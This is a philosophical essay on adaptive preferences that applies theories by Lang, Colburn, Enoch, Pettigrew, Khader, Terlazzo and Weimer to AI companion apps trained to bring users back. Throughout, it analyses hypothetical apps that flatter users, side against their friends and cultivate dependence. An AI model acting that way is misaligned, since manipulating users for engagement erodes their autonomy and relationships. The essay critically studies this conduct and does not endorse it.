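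Lang recognises that an adviser may change the values it is supposed to describe, and calls this the "interference problem". People often give machines more authority than they deserve, so a user might accept a false statement about their own values and then change to match it. Lang expects the danger to be greatest for people who consult the adviser constantly, who are impressionable or socially isolated, or whose adviser exploits their biases and emotions. Someone who talks to a companion app every evening instead of seeing friends fits this description.

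Lang replies that all sources of advice influence people, including friends and advertisers, and that a personalised adviser at least starts from the user's own commitments and has their consent. Lang suggests that advisers should by default stick to factual claims and state them in the least biased way possible. This is a reasonable defence of a separate adviser, but it is less convincing for a companion app that asks users to judge the app itself. A flattering companion might reassure someone who asked whether they were spending too many evenings with it, much as flattery reassured people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

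Enoch's article suggests a stricter standard. Enoch accepts that a person can make a want their own even if it had a bad origin, perhaps by understanding what was wrong with that origin and endorsing the want with "eyes wide open". But it seems the motives for endorsing it must not have the same defect. If the app that fostered a want also supplies the user's reasons for approving of it, the endorsement probably fails this condition.

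Guided reflection can still have some value. Brown describes Hao, a bisexual man in a long marriage to a woman, who notices a lot of LGBTQ+ content in his social media feed. This prompts him to think about what his bisexuality means to him, and he answers for himself the question that the feed raised. A companion app could likewise prompt its user to think about their friends and then say no more about it. If the app profits from use, we have less reason to suspect its influence when a user decides to cut back after talking to it than when they decide to carry on.

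Christman's test also requires a true account of how the want arose, and people seldom have one. Brown's second character, Farah, thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim but keeps seeing content aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and starts seeing less of her conservative relatives. But she may be getting that content because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Brown cites research showing that users often invent inaccurate theories of how their feeds work. A person who is wrong about how a want arose can keep or reject it when they would have done the opposite had they known its true history.

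### The earlier self or the present one

An adviser that judges by the user's own values must also decide which values to use when the user's values change. Lang calls this the "Anchoring Problem". The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold the user to the values they started with, or it can "chase the horizon" and follow whatever they value now.

In Lang's example, an adviser reminds a user who is a lapsed vegetarian that they want to give up meat, and the user replies that this is not who they are. The adviser may have misunderstood the user from the start, or the user's values may have changed. The user may also still hold the old values but find it easier to disown them than to live up to them. An adviser that always holds users to their earlier values will fail to recognise a real change of mind, while one that always defers to what they say now will accept every excuse.

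Lang proposes to tell these cases apart through conversation. If the user says they never held the value, the adviser may have made a mistake. If they say they no longer hold it, they may have changed. Feeling that they have betrayed themselves suggests weakness of will, while feeling estranged from the old value suggests a real change. Lang would support the values the user has deliberately endorsed by default, but would let the user challenge them. An abrupt, major change with no obvious motive would need a fuller explanation than a small one with a clear motive.

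These signs would probably not show that an AI had cultivated a want. The first user's preference grew over many weeks, so no single step was abrupt. Each step had a motive, because the app was pleasant and the friends were sometimes dull. By the end, the user may feel estranged from the sociable person they used to be, which Lang would count as evidence of a genuine change. The change is genuine in that the user is not making excuses. But Lang's signs distinguish changed values from weakness of will, and they are little help in identifying what caused the change.

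The two policies resemble scoring the ten weeks of evenings by the user's original ratings or by their changed ones, and both carry the risks Carroll and colleagues described. The user might have outgrown the original values anyway, and the app may have produced the present ones.

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, gives a reason to think that neither standpoint is simply the right one. Terlazzo argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for its holder from one point in time and bad from another. Some experiences change people so much that different things become good for them. After such a change, what a person has adapted to wanting may now be better for them than the alternatives, even though a different change might have been better for them beforehand. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold on the most widely defended theories of well-being.

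Suppose the first user felt restless a year ago and could have come to love either the app or a local choir. They now love the app and have never learned to sing, so an evening with the app may be better for them than choir practice. That is a reason to leave them alone, but it does not show that the app was the better choice a year ago. Someone about to install the app today is in the position the first user was in then. When a company trains its next model on the approval of people it has already changed, it uses their judgment after the change to decide what will happen to people who could still choose either one.

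### Putting the question to the two users

Suppose a friend asks each user whether they are glad to prefer the app. The first user might say no, because they miss being someone who went out. The test then works as its supporters hope, because the friend can offer to call round on Thursdays without telling the user that their judgment is faulty.

The first user might also say yes. If the friend then explains how the company trained the app, the user may get angry and change their mind, or they may shrug and say they like the evenings anyway. The friend couldn't tell from the second answer whether the user has understood the influence and made the want their own, or whether the app has changed their idea of what friendship is for.

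The second user might say no for a reason unrelated to the app. They would rather not be housebound, and if they could go out easily, they would not want to prefer a chatbot. A careless observer would conclude that this user rejects the want. The second user might also be furious to learn that inaccessible buses caused the preference, yet still regard it as sensible. Like Elster's check for adaptation, a crude reflection test could clear the first user and cast doubt on the second.

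An observer can correct the test by asking whether each user endorses the want in their actual circumstances, but must know something about how those circumstances arose to tell whether this is the right question. The second user, who finds going out exhausting, would probably say they are glad to enjoy the app. The first user could give a similar answer once their friends have drifted away. The question is fair to the second user because the app did not make them housebound. In the first user's case, it is too generous to the company because the app helped to drive the friends away.

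### Better conditions for reflection, and their price

Both users have said that they do not want to be questioned, so even asking them to reflect goes against a stated wish. The least intrusive remedy is for the company to tell every user, without asking for a response, that it trained the app to bring people back and what its trials found about the effects on users in general. This singles nobody out, but users would not learn how far the app influenced them individually, and some will not read the disclosure.

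A break from the app might let the user judge it with less of its influence, but it can also distort their judgment. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people with the warmer versions of the AI grew sadder as the end of their daily access approached. Someone who answers after two days without the app may be reporting how much they miss it. After two months, they may have decided that it was never any good, as the fox did with the grapes it couldn't reach. A break would also be much harder on the second user than on the first. Two weeks without the app might send the first user back to their friends, but it would leave the second user alone every evening.

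The company could make breaks voluntary, as the phone limits were. This respects the user's final say, and the high uptake in that experiment suggests that many people would accept. But voluntary breaks would tend to miss the people the objection is about, who see nothing wrong and so have no reason to take one.

Other people can help a user reflect because they may remember what the user used to care about. Brown argues that friends and relatives are a crucial source of self-knowledge, partly because they can explain why they recommend something. But they also have their own interests. The first user's friends may want the user's company back, and the hungry woman's relatives may be the people who taught her to eat last. The second user has few visitors and might have to discuss a private part of their life with a support worker. Because that worker also decides how much help they receive,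 the user would have good reason to give whatever answer seems safest.

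## Judging a want by how it was formed

If an influence can change both what people want and the standards by which they judge their wants, asking them to reflect may reveal little. Ben Colburn, David Enoch and Richard Pettigrew instead look at how the want was formed. None of them objects to outside influence as such, because almost every want owes something to it. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, Colburn (2015) gives the example of someone who lends a friend a Handel CD to get them hooked on the composer. If it works, the friend's new taste came from someone else's plan, but there is nothing wrong with it. It is harder to explain how objectionable influences differ from this one.

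### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn holds that autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable and live by that decision. The decision is their own only if they would endorse what they pursue if they thought about it, and only if their thinking is independent. Covert influence undermines independence. An influence is covert when it explains a want only as long as the person doesn't know about it. An influence can be unconscious without being covert. A geneticist may never have asked herself why she chose cancer research over a career as a pianist, but if she worked out the reason, it would still explain her choice.

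Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. The audience comes out wanting ice cream and thinks this is because it is delicious. If the manager told them about the adverts, some might still want it, but the adverts alone could no longer explain a sincere preference. People would either find their own reasons, such as the heat, or see the desire as a craving they would rather not have. Crisp thinks more ordinary advertising can work in a similar way. An advert might link a cosmetics brand, Pongo Peach, to an unconscious desire for adventure, even though it would be laughable if it openly told adventurous people to buy the make-up.

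Colburn locates the problem in a gap between a person's own explanation of a want and the explanation an observer would give. If a harpist says she practises because playing well matters to her, an observer would say the same. A cult member may say she is committed because she has seen the light, but an observer who knows that the cult brainwashed her will attribute her commitment to the brainwashing.

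Colburn (2015) calls a preference "authentic" only if satisfying it makes the person's life go better, and argues that no preference with a covert explanation is authentic. On this view, a company that covertly produced a want cannot count satisfying it as a benefit. The evening might still do the user good by satisfying another want that the app had no part in forming, such as a wish to rest. Colburn also imagines a worker who stops wanting to run the company she works for because of the sexism she meets there. Interfering now might only make things worse for her, but one can still ask whether her life would have gone better if she had kept her ambition.

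Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn's argument does not show that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences. Some cases seem harmless. Suppose a music teacher praises a shy pupil far more than she deserves, and the praise works only because she believes it. Thirty years later she loves the piano, and it would be odd to call that love defective. Colburn could answer that the praise no longer explains why she plays, since she now has reasons an observer would accept. But this answer implies that covert influence can wear off, so someone has to judge when it has.

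### Wants that injustice has shaped

Enoch doubts that anyone can list the bad influences on preferences without making moral judgments, because deciding what counts as coercion or manipulation requires them. It also isn't clear that deeply oppressed people are always coerced or manipulated. Enoch's test therefore includes a moral judgment about whether injustice, meaning a violation of the person's rights or entitlements, shaped the preference "in the appropriate way". If it did, the preference is less autonomous.

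The fox in the fable passes this test, because nobody wronged him by growing the grapes on a high vine. But if he had a right to some grapes within easy reach, and he stopped wanting grapes because someone took them away, his new preference would be less autonomous, although his psychology might be exactly the same.

The phrase "in the appropriate way" excludes some preferences that injustice caused. Enoch imagines a kidnapper who locks someone up for years in a room with a piano and not much else. The prisoner learns to love playing and still loves it after release. The kidnapping helped cause this love, but its injustice was unrelated to the music. Enoch admits to having no general account of which causal routes count, and relies on people to recognise the odd ones.

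Autonomy also comes in degrees on this account. The more serious the injustice and the more it contributed to a preference, the less autonomous the preference is. The preference may still be autonomous if something innocent would have produced it anyway. Its autonomy does not depend on what the person ends up wanting, so an app that used lies to make its users see more of their friends could leave them with an admirable want that was not fully theirs.

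Enoch is less confident than Colburn that a want's history affects the benefit of satisfying it. If preferences are like itches, satisfying one helps no matter what caused it. But the person loses the value of being the author of their own life. An observer could therefore accept that the first user gets what they want every evening, and even that this is good for them, and still think they lack something valuable.

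### Keeping the final say

A person can have a want that fails this test and still have full authority over what to do about it. Enoch illustrates this with an example from John Stuart Mill, who condemned Mormon polygamy but thought the state should not forcibly stop it, because the women took part voluntarily. Enoch thinks Mill should have asked how the women came to be willing. If an unjust upbringing shaped a woman's wish to become a man's third wife, her choice lacks non-alienation, because the commitments behind it are not truly hers. But the choice is still hers to make, and anyone who refused to accept it would violate her sovereignty.

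Denying that a want is authentic is therefore not by itself a reason to interfere with it. Enoch also thinks the denial doesn't insult the person who suffered the injustice, since the fault lies with whoever caused it.

People often let others make bad choices out of respect for their right to shape their own lives. Enoch argues that this reason not to interfere disappears when someone has a preference only because their oppressors implanted it. Accepting the choice then does not show respect, and Enoch adds, "Perhaps you respect them precisely by refusing to play along." Enoch supports this with an example about helping people. A person has some reason to help with a friend's slightly foolish project because it is the friend's, but that reason is surely weaker if an injustice to the friend produced the project.

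Enoch calls this conclusion dangerous and qualifies it heavily. Since autonomy comes in degrees, the reason for restraint usually weakens rather than disappearing. Other reasons for restraint remain, such as the fact that interventions have downsides and often fail. Losing one reason for restraint also does not create a reason to intervene. And the argument does not apply to people who choose the best of several bad options, because their preferences may be entirely their own. Taking that option away without improving the others would insult people who are already badly off.

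Most importantly, the first user still has sovereignty, even without non-alienation. Enoch leaves open how much sovereignty should count on its own, and the user's case depends heavily on the answer. If sovereignty matters much more than non-alienation, the user's friends have almost as much reason not to interfere as they would if the want were authentic. Enoch suggests that somewhat weaker reasons might outweigh sovereignty when non-alienation is absent.

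The argument has a clearer consequence for people who rely on someone's consent. Enoch describes a young woman who wants above all to compose music. After someone lies to her about her prospects, she comes to prefer philosophy and lets another person take her instruments. Her consent may not have full force, even if the person who takes them did not tell the lie. By the same reasoning, if the companion company produced the first user's want by wronging them, the user's agreement to renew a subscription or share their conversations for training may count for less. The company can decline to rely on that agreement without stopping the user from doing anything.

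### Preferences that oppression improved

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, objects that injustice sometimes produces preferences that seem perfectly autonomous. A gay man in a severely homophobic society values self-sufficiency, but he cannot stop street attacks and police intimidation alone, so he reluctantly joins an activist group. Over time, the shared work becomes part of what gives his life meaning. Even if he could now defeat homophobia alone, he would choose to do it with the others. Oppression directly shaped this preference, yet Pettigrew hesitates to call the man's choices non-autonomous.

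Enoch could reply that people can make a preference their own by endorsing it knowing where it came from, and the activist always knew why he had joined. This reply works less well for Pettigrew's other example, a society that thinks men are innately wise and so never criticises boys or holds them to account. Girls grow up with plenty of freedom, but adults correct them when they are selfish or cruel. The men turn out badly and the women develop sound values. The society wrongs the women by assuming that only they need correction, and this assumption shaped their values. A woman raised this way might never have thought about the injustice, but it would be strange to say that her kindness is not really hers.

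Pettigrew's own proposal, in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, addresses why some preferences formed under unjust social pressure can support valid consent while others cannot. Suppose a man's family punished him whenever he wanted anything for himself, until he sincerely put everyone else first, and he now offers a guest an ornament for that reason. Pettigrew thinks the guest would be wrong to take it. Or suppose a patient agrees to a dangerous operation because films, schools and parents taught that only productive lives have value. That consent also seems less than fully effective.

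In a contrasting case, Holt has never wanted children but has one because of pressure from a partner and from a society that penalises childless people. Raising the child changes how Holt sees the work involved. Imaginative play, for example, once seemed dull and repetitive but now seems part of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective, even though unjust pressure led to the first.

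Pettigrew explains the difference by how much each process leaves to the person. The family's punishments left the man little room to decide what to care about. The patient had room to decide but lacked the resources, such as access to other ways of thinking. Involuntary hypnosis would thwart a person's agency entirely. Holt was under pressure to spend time with a child, but then paid attention to the child and was free to reach any conclusion. The activist's case seems similar, since oppression drove him into the group but working with its members changed his mind. In a longer paper, also called *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, Pettigrew (2026) sorts a wider range of mechanisms this way.

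### A system that satisfies the wants it instils

Pettigrew also objects that Enoch's criterion may be circular. In one imagined society, the roles open to women involve caring for others, while the roles open to men reward pursuing their own interests. Women grow up fairly altruistic and men fairly self-centred, though neither to an unreasonable degree, and everyone gets a role that suits them perfectly.

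Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether it satisfies people's preferences, not counting any that are adaptive in the bad way. But on Enoch's criterion, whether these preferences are adaptive in the bad way depends on whether the society is oppressive. Since neither question can be answered before the other, there may be no fact of the matter. Pettigrew stresses that the difficulty is not a lack of evidence.

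No real society fits people's wants to its roles so neatly, but a companion app could come closer, because training can reward it equally for meeting a want and for creating one that it then meets. Suppose the only possible complaint against the company behind it is that it fails to give users what they want. Two accounts are then consistent, however many users rate the app highly. In the first, the company does its users no injustice, so their wants are their own, so satisfying them counts in the company's favour and there is no injustice. In the second, the company treats its users unjustly, so their wants are not fully their own, so satisfying them does not count and the injustice stands.

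The circle depends on the assumption that justice is partly a matter of satisfying preferences. A follower of Nussbaum could reject that assumption and name things people are owed whether or not they want them, but would then have to say what a company owes a chatbot's users. Enoch accepts that a full account of which preferences are autonomous needs a full theory of justice, but thinks clear cases of injustice will often be enough.

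### Whether a lie breaks the circle

Enoch adds that the injustice cannot be the same loss of autonomy it is supposed to explain, but it can be a separate or earlier wrong. A lie meets this condition. Suppose the company tells new users that it trains the app only to support their well-being, when it actually trains the app to bring them back. An investigator could establish this from the company's statements and training records without knowing what any user wants. If the lie helped produce a user's want, only the second story remains, however satisfied the user is.

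Pettigrew also treats deception as a problem in its own right. A summary of lectures given in 2025, published in the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's *Oxford Philosophy 2026*, lists coercion and deception alongside unjust pressure as ways of forming preferences that deprive consent of its usual force.

Whether deception is wrong may depend on people's preferences, since the audience at a magic show agrees beforehand to be fooled. A happy user might also say that they don't mind what the company told them, but this indifference came afterwards, and the app may have produced it. As long as only agreement from before the influence can excuse the lie, we avoid the circularity of judging the app by preferences it may have produced.

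Proving that a company lied about its training doesn't by itself show that the lie shaped a user's want. A user who never read the company's statement might have formed the same habit if the statement had been true. A company might also cultivate the want while saying nothing about its training or describing it accurately. Silence is deceptive only if users were entitled to be told, and whether they were is itself a question about justice. If there was no deception, both stories can be told again unless critics can identify some other wrong.

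One candidate comes from a discussion of high-pressure selling in the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Abstracts SAP Annual Conference 2026* (2026). Some high-pressure selling seems wrong even when it involves no separate wrong, such as deception, because the salesperson can create beliefs and desires by overwhelming the customer's mental defences. The contributor proposes a right to mental integrity, comparable to the right that protects people's bodies. A salesperson could violate this right even if the customer ended up delighted, so appealing to it would break the circle. It is harder to say whether a companion app violates the right, because the app works through weeks of pleasant conversation and nothing overwhelms the first user on any one evening.

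### The two users' histories

Colburn's test gives different results for the first user depending on what the app did. If the user returns because the app is warm, they can say, "I go back because it's kind and easy to talk to", and an observer would give much the same explanation. Knowing the company's motive need not spoil the user's enjoyment, just as diners can enjoy a waiter's friendliness while knowing that it earns tips. But if the app flatters the user by repeatedly telling them that their friends are unreasonable, the user enjoys this as an honest opinion, and could not keep doing so once they knew that the app would say the same to almost anyone. Similarly, the fox cannot believe that the grapes are sour if he knows that he believes it only because they are out of reach.

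This may excuse the company too easily. The kind of warmth that increased people's interest in AI companionship in Kirk and colleagues' trial could pass Colburn's test. That warmth also came with more flattery, so it would be hard to say how much of any one user's want came from the warmth and how much from the flattery.

On Pettigrew's proposal, the first user had plenty of room. Nobody punished them for going out, and like Holt they spent a long time with the thing they came to prefer. But unlike the app, Holt's child hadn't been redesigned to keep Holt at home. If the app always took the user's side against their friends, the user was also short of resources, because they never got to consider the friendships fairly. A different user of the same app might have had conversations that left the question open. Applying the proposal here also stretches it, since Pettigrew limits it to unjust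 social pressure.

The housebound user passes Colburn's test easily, because they can correctly state the reason for their preference. They would fail only if they had talked themselves out of caring about their friends without noticing, as the fox did with the grapes.

Enoch's criterion is less predictable. If illness alone keeps the second user at home, there is no injustice. Suppose instead that the local council refuses to provide transport to which the user is entitled. If the user would still rather see friends and settles for the app because there is no transport, they are choosing the best available option, and that choice keeps its full protection. But if the council's refusal has changed what the user wants, so that they would now choose the app even if transport were available, their preference is less autonomous.

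So if the company has violated nobody's rights, Enoch's criterion could count against the housebound user's want but not the first user's. Enoch would say this reflects badly on the council, not the user. But it also means the criterion cannot pick out AI-cultivated wants unless someone first shows that cultivating them was unjust. Pettigrew's proposal gives less reason to question the housebound user's want, because that user has compared the app with the alternatives and could have reached a different view.

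### Shaping that nobody intended

The engineers who trained the app to bring people back may never have decided that it should flatter anyone, and they may be as unaware of it as the user. The flattery is still covert by Colburn's definition if it works only while the user mistakes it for an honest opinion. The definition requires only that the true explanation for a want be hidden from the person who has the want. Nobody has to be hiding it, just as nobody plotted against the fox.

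Enoch's criterion is met if the training violated a right the users had, even if nobody planned the violation. The main example is a patriarchal social order, which can routinely violate women's rights without anyone having designed it. A violation would be hard to show if the company had no reason to expect its app to change what people want. It would be easier to show if the company had seen trial results that point to such an effect and carried on without telling anyone.

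Critics could go further and say that any undisclosed commercial influence is unjust. People's tastes in songs, clothes and breakfast cereals would then count as less autonomous too. Enoch is willing to accept that many preferences are less than fully autonomous, and sees this as a worry about politics, not about the theory. But the wider the definition of injustice, the less the criterion helps decide which of a million users' wants deserve less weight.

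Room and resources also do not depend on intentions. An investigator could check whether the app made it awkward to leave a conversation, or whether it ever presented the friends' point of view, without knowing what the engineers intended. But Pettigrew's proposal still starts from unjust pressure, so it requires a judgment about justice, only at an earlier stage.

### What telling users changes

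Disclosure helps most before a want has formed. If new users learn how the company trains the app, they are no longer deceived about its purpose and have a reason to take its compliments less seriously. A want that develops anyway is more likely to be their own. But a general notice may have little effect weeks later, when the app asks a sympathetic question just as the user is about to log off. An app equivalent to the honest Pongo Peach advert would add, "I ask because people who get this question tend to stay longer." If users stayed after reading that, the question probably would not have influenced them covertly.

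The result is harder to interpret when people are told after the want has formed. Colburn accepts that someone can learn about a covert influence and keep the want, in which case something else now explains it. So if 90% of users kept their habits after such a notice, the company could not conclude that it had covertly influenced only the other 10%. Some of the 90% might have found their own reasons to continue, and others might be continuing because of a craving they dislike. On Enoch's account, the notice gives users some of the understanding they need to make the want their own, though it cannot change what happened.

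People can also ask for an influence they will not notice. Colburn mentions someone who cannot change their own preferences and turns to an expert in covert methods. Colburn still treats this as character planning because the person knowingly decided to use those methods. The housebound user might likewise ask the app to help them miss travelling less and leave the technique to the app, whereas the first user never asked for any such influence.

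### Who could know the history

A person under a covert influence cannot recognise, while it is working, that it explains what they want. The first user's friends can see that the user has changed, but not why. Even the company's records don't show what the user would have wanted without the app. Enoch's criterion requires comparing that with what the user wants now, because it makes the autonomy of a preference depend on how large a part injustice played in producing it.

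Investigating how a want was formed can itself do harm, and Enoch warns that it may be morally unacceptable because of what it involves. To reconstruct how the first user lost interest in their friends, someone might have to read months of private conversations and interview the friends. The housebound user would have to go through the same investigation to be cleared. Enoch recommends modesty about judging individual histories, and notes that erring on the side of safety may not help, because leaving people alone is not always the safe choice.

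Some histories are easier to establish than others. If the company told every user the same lie about its training, an outsider could prove it from the company's records without reading any conversations. That would show that the company had wronged its users and would be a reason to distrust their approval as evidence that they benefited. It would not show whether the lie had changed what any particular user wanted.

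## Judging the options and the outcome together with the person

When nobody can tell how a want arose, an observer can still ask how it affects the person's life and what else that person could have chosen. Serene Khader, Rosa Terlazzo and Steven Weimer build their theories of adaptive preferences on these two questions. All three want to criticise oppression without treating oppressed people as unfit to run their own lives, but they disagree about how much each question should count.

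### Khader's definition

Under Khader's 2011 definition, which Ann Cudd quotes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, an adaptive preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, a minimal and deliberately vague standard of a decent human life. The person formed the preference under conditions that do not support basic flourishing. It is also one "that we believe people might be persuaded to transform" if they examined it and experienced better conditions.

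A preference must meet all three parts of the definition to count as adaptive. Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, gives two examples that don't. An oppressed woman may prefer pineapple to mango, but this does her no harm. Someone who takes up an extreme sport may be risking their life, but they chose it in good conditions. The undernourished woman's preference for a small meal fits the definition if she might come to want more after talking it over and having more food in the house.

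Khader drops Elster's requirements that the change in preference be unconscious and irrational, and that the person downgrade something they can't have. She also avoids saying that bad conditions cause the preference, because this might make the people who hold it look like mere victims. In a later article she calls such preferences "causally related" to deprivation, but only in the sense that they would disappear with better conditions or information.

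The definition doesn't mention autonomy either, because Khader thinks the problem is the woman's deprivation, not her attitudes. Cudd replies that if the woman's autonomy is not the problem, she has no skills of self-government to improve and seems to need outside help.

### Deliberative perfectionism

Perfectionism is the view that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Khader's version is "deliberative" because outsiders start with only a rough idea of what those things are and work out the rest with the people concerned.

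Suppose an official visits a village where the women eat too little. The official starts from the vague idea that a decent life includes enough food. Before diagnosing anything, the official must rule out the errors Khader warns of, such as mistaking a forced trade-off for a real preference. The official then asks the women what living well would mean to them and what prevents it. They might say that the food runs out before the harvest, or that a mother-in-law serves the meals and would take offence if anyone asked for more. The official uses their answers to refine the idea of flourishing and change the plan, perhaps from a nutrition class to a grain store.

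Khader expects such conversations to find common ground because people with adaptive preferences rarely lose all desire for what is good for them. A woman who always eats last might still hide some of her earnings from her husband. Khader wants reformers to notice such resistance and build on it. She also thinks an adaptive preference can be a rational basis for a choice, in which case reformers should change only the conditions. Cudd asks why anyone should call such a preference adaptive, since nothing is wrong with it.

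### Terlazzo's test of the options

Terlazzo distinguishes two kinds of respect and objects that perfectionism withholds the second even when it forces nobody to do anything. "Primary recognition respect" means letting people live by their own convictions, as a government does when it makes sure that everyone can eat well but leaves them free to fast. "Secondary recognition respect" means treating people as authorities on their own good. A government fails to show this if it declares certain convictions incompatible with a truly human life, even if people remain free to act on them. Private citizens may think one another mistaken, but an official declaration creates two classes of citizens, because the state trusts only some of them about their own good.

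Terlazzo mainly criticizes Nussbaum but extends the criticism to Khader, and also identifies an unfairness in theories that classify a preference as adaptive by both its content and its origin in deprivation. Two women might both believe, after long thought, that girls should not go to school, though only the first had a school place as a child. If the second woman's belief is adaptive because of its content and origin, she can lose the label only by changing her mind, while the first never had it. Khader's third condition softens this result, because a belief that would survive better circumstances is not adaptive on her definition.

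In the thesis *Adaptive preferences and children's options*, Terlazzo counts a preference as autonomous only if the person developed it after exposure to alternatives that were both live and valuable. An alternative is live if the person can reasonably see themselves taking it, given their present values and ambitions. A scholarship in a distant city may be valuable without being live for a mother who cannot imagine leaving her children. Terlazzo calls the account "indirectly substantive" because it sets a standard for the options but no limit on what a person may prefer. On this account, a woman's preference for her husband to make all the family's decisions deserves full deference if she chose it from among valuable alternatives.

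Begon adds, from Terlazzo's other work, that the person must have reflected critically on the preference, and that the test covers only preferences central to their plans or sense of self, which excludes preferences about fruit. Terlazzo also distinguishes the general capacity for autonomy from its exercise on a particular occasion, so someone who formed one preference without real alternatives may still be capable of running her own life.

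### Weimer's two mixed theories

Steven Weimer's *Political efficacy, respect for agency, and adaptive preferences* (2017) finds both accounts incomplete. Suppose the undernourished woman gets more food and time to think, and still gives most of the food to her husband. Khader would no longer call her preference adaptive, although she is as hungry as before. That change is hard to explain if only flourishing matters. Weimer thinks it matters that she has now chosen the arrangement for herself, which is a matter of autonomy.

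Terlazzo's account has the opposite gap because it leaves out whether a preference harms anyone. A woman might have devoted her life to embroidery because girls in her village had no other pastime. She had no real alternatives, but reformers have no urgent reason to worry about her embroidery. Weimer therefore proposes two theories on which a preference is adaptive only if it both conflicts with basic flourishing and is non-autonomous.

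| Theory | Must the preference conflict with basic flourishing? | What must the person have lacked? |
|---|---|---|
| Khader | Yes | Conditions that support flourishing, in which the preference might well change |
| Terlazzo | No | Live and valuable alternatives to reflect on |
| Weimer's first theory | Yes | Live and valuable alternatives that the person recognised |
| Weimer's second theory | Yes | Live alternatives that the person recognised, whatever others think of their value |

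The last two rows give different results for a man with clinical depression who does not want to seek help. Suppose he has compared not seeking help with drinking more or sleeping through the weekends, and outsiders see no value in either. His preference is adaptive under Weimer's first theory, because he had no valuable alternatives, but it is his own under the second, because he had options that he considered worth serious thought.

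The first theory is more useful politically because it identifies more of the preferences that reformers worry about, but applying it means overruling the man's own view of what is worth considering. Weimer thinks respect for a person's agency should take priority over political usefulness, and so prefers the second. The case also shows a drawback of putting agency first, because depression can affect which options seem worth considering.

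### Would the want survive better options?

Khader and Weimer both discuss what it means when someone keeps a preference after exposure to better options. For Khader, a preference is not adaptive if the person *would* keep it in better conditions. Terlazzo requires that the person actually kept it after reflecting on real alternatives. Khader's test can count a preference as non-adaptive even if the person has never had a good alternative, but somebody has to guess whether the person would keep it.

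The question works well when the problem is scarcity. If more food arrives and the woman eats it, her old preference depended on the shortage. But a want that an AI system has fostered could persist after the user sees better options, even if the system's influence was objectionable. The first user came to prefer the app while friends lived nearby, so the better option was there from the start.

The app may also have changed the standard by which the user judges the alternatives. In *Relational Co-Adaptation in Emotionally Supportive AI*, Shi (2026) draws on earlier research to argue that older adults with AI companions can come to judge people against the AI's constant responsiveness, and so find them demanding or unreliable. After an ordinary dinner with a friend who was tired and interrupted a lot, a user who applies this standard may be even more convinced that the app is better company.

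The result also depends on how long the exposure lasts. In the earlier ten-week example, the user by the end rated an evening of chat 9 and an evening with friends 3. Suppose each evening with friends now raises the rating for friends by 1, up to a maximum of 8, and lowers the rating for chat by 0.5. After three evenings, friends score 6 and chat 7.5, so the user still prefers chat. After four they tie at 7, and after six, friends score 8 and chat 6. A company that ran a three-evening trial would conclude that the want was robust, while a friend who insisted on six evenings would conclude that it wasn't.

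The longer trial isn't necessarily fairer. Six evenings might restore an old taste or create a new one. The user's original preference for friends was no more stable, since two weeks of chat reversed it. Each preference changes after enough exposure to the other option, so the test can't show which preference to trust. An observer would need some other reason to decide, such as the loss of the friendships or the way the app changed what the user wanted.

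### When deliberation does harm

Khader's method relies on the person wanting to live well, and she accepts that people who don't are the hard cases. A user might say, "I know I'm losing my friends, and I don't care what happens to me." Cudd suggests that Khader could point to the harm that adaptive preferences do to others by reinforcing oppression. That harm isn't much reason to interfere with how the user spends their evenings, which mostly affects the user, but it is a reason for the company not to train on the user's approval, because the next model will affect other people.

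Even people who want to flourish may suffer when someone asks them to reconsider. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020), a paper in the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia*, broadly supports Khader but proposes replacing the term "preferences" with "beliefs", "choices", "desires" and "values". The undernourished woman's small meal could reflect a belief, a choice or a desire, but it might also reflect a value, if she regards eating last as part of being a good wife.

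The paper argues that values are especially risky to challenge because they are central to a person's sense of meaning and self. Attempts to change them can cause inner conflict and distress and leave the person less able to act. Communities hold some values sacred, treating them as infinitely valuable and regarding even weighing them against something else as a violation. Just inviting a person to deliberate about such a value can do harm.

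The first user may just want pleasant evenings, which a friend can discuss with them casually. But some users may come to see the companion as a partner to whom they owe loyalty. Asking them whether a choir would be just as good might hurt as much as asking the same about a spouse. No community backs this loyalty, so it isn't sacred in the paper's sense, but the distress could still be severe. According to the paper, anyone planning an intervention should take such distress into account. It is a stronger reason against trying to change someone's values than against offering them another way to spend the evening.

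A third objection is that all these theories start too late. *Adaptive preferences in medicine* (2026) proposes a "subjectivity-first" account of preferences about health. *Before we judge the preference* (2026), by the same author in BMJ, explains that people's lives shape which possibilities look viable to them and which never appear as options at all, so circumstances do more than constrain a chooser who is already formed. Before judging a preference, a clinician should therefore ask how it came to make sense to the patient.

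The inquiry has two parts. Suppose a patient refuses a treatment that requires three clinic visits a week. The "ecosystemic" part covers the norms and material conditions around the patient, such as the clinic's opening hours and an employer who dismisses people for absence. The "configurational" part covers how the patient interprets and handles these pressures, perhaps as someone who has always provided for a family. An evening clinic might solve the scheduling problem, but the patient might still think that someone who provides for a family does not take time off to be ill.

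This is a useful warning for anyone who expects a new option to be enough. But learning why a refusal makes sense does not settle what to do if the patient will die without treatment. A clinician cannot easily settle it by appealing to autonomy either. *First among equals?* argues that it is very hard to draw a principled line between ordinary autonomous preferences and inappropriately adaptive ones, especially one that clinicians could use with real patients.

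### What the theories imply for the first user

Whether the first user's preference is adaptive on Khader's definition depends largely on what the evenings with the app have replaced. Preferring an app on weekday evenings is compatible with basic flourishing if the user still sees people at work and at weekends, but it may not be if the app is now the user's only company. Even then, the user formed the preference in comfortable conditions, unless the app itself counts as a bad condition. Khader developed her definition for people living with poverty and oppression, and it fits this case poorly.

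The user would probably also pass Terlazzo's test, because seeing the friends was a valuable alternative and, at least at first, a live one. The result would change if the app had persuaded the user early on that the friends were tired of them. The user might then have been unable to imagine calling anyone, even with the friends a short walk away.

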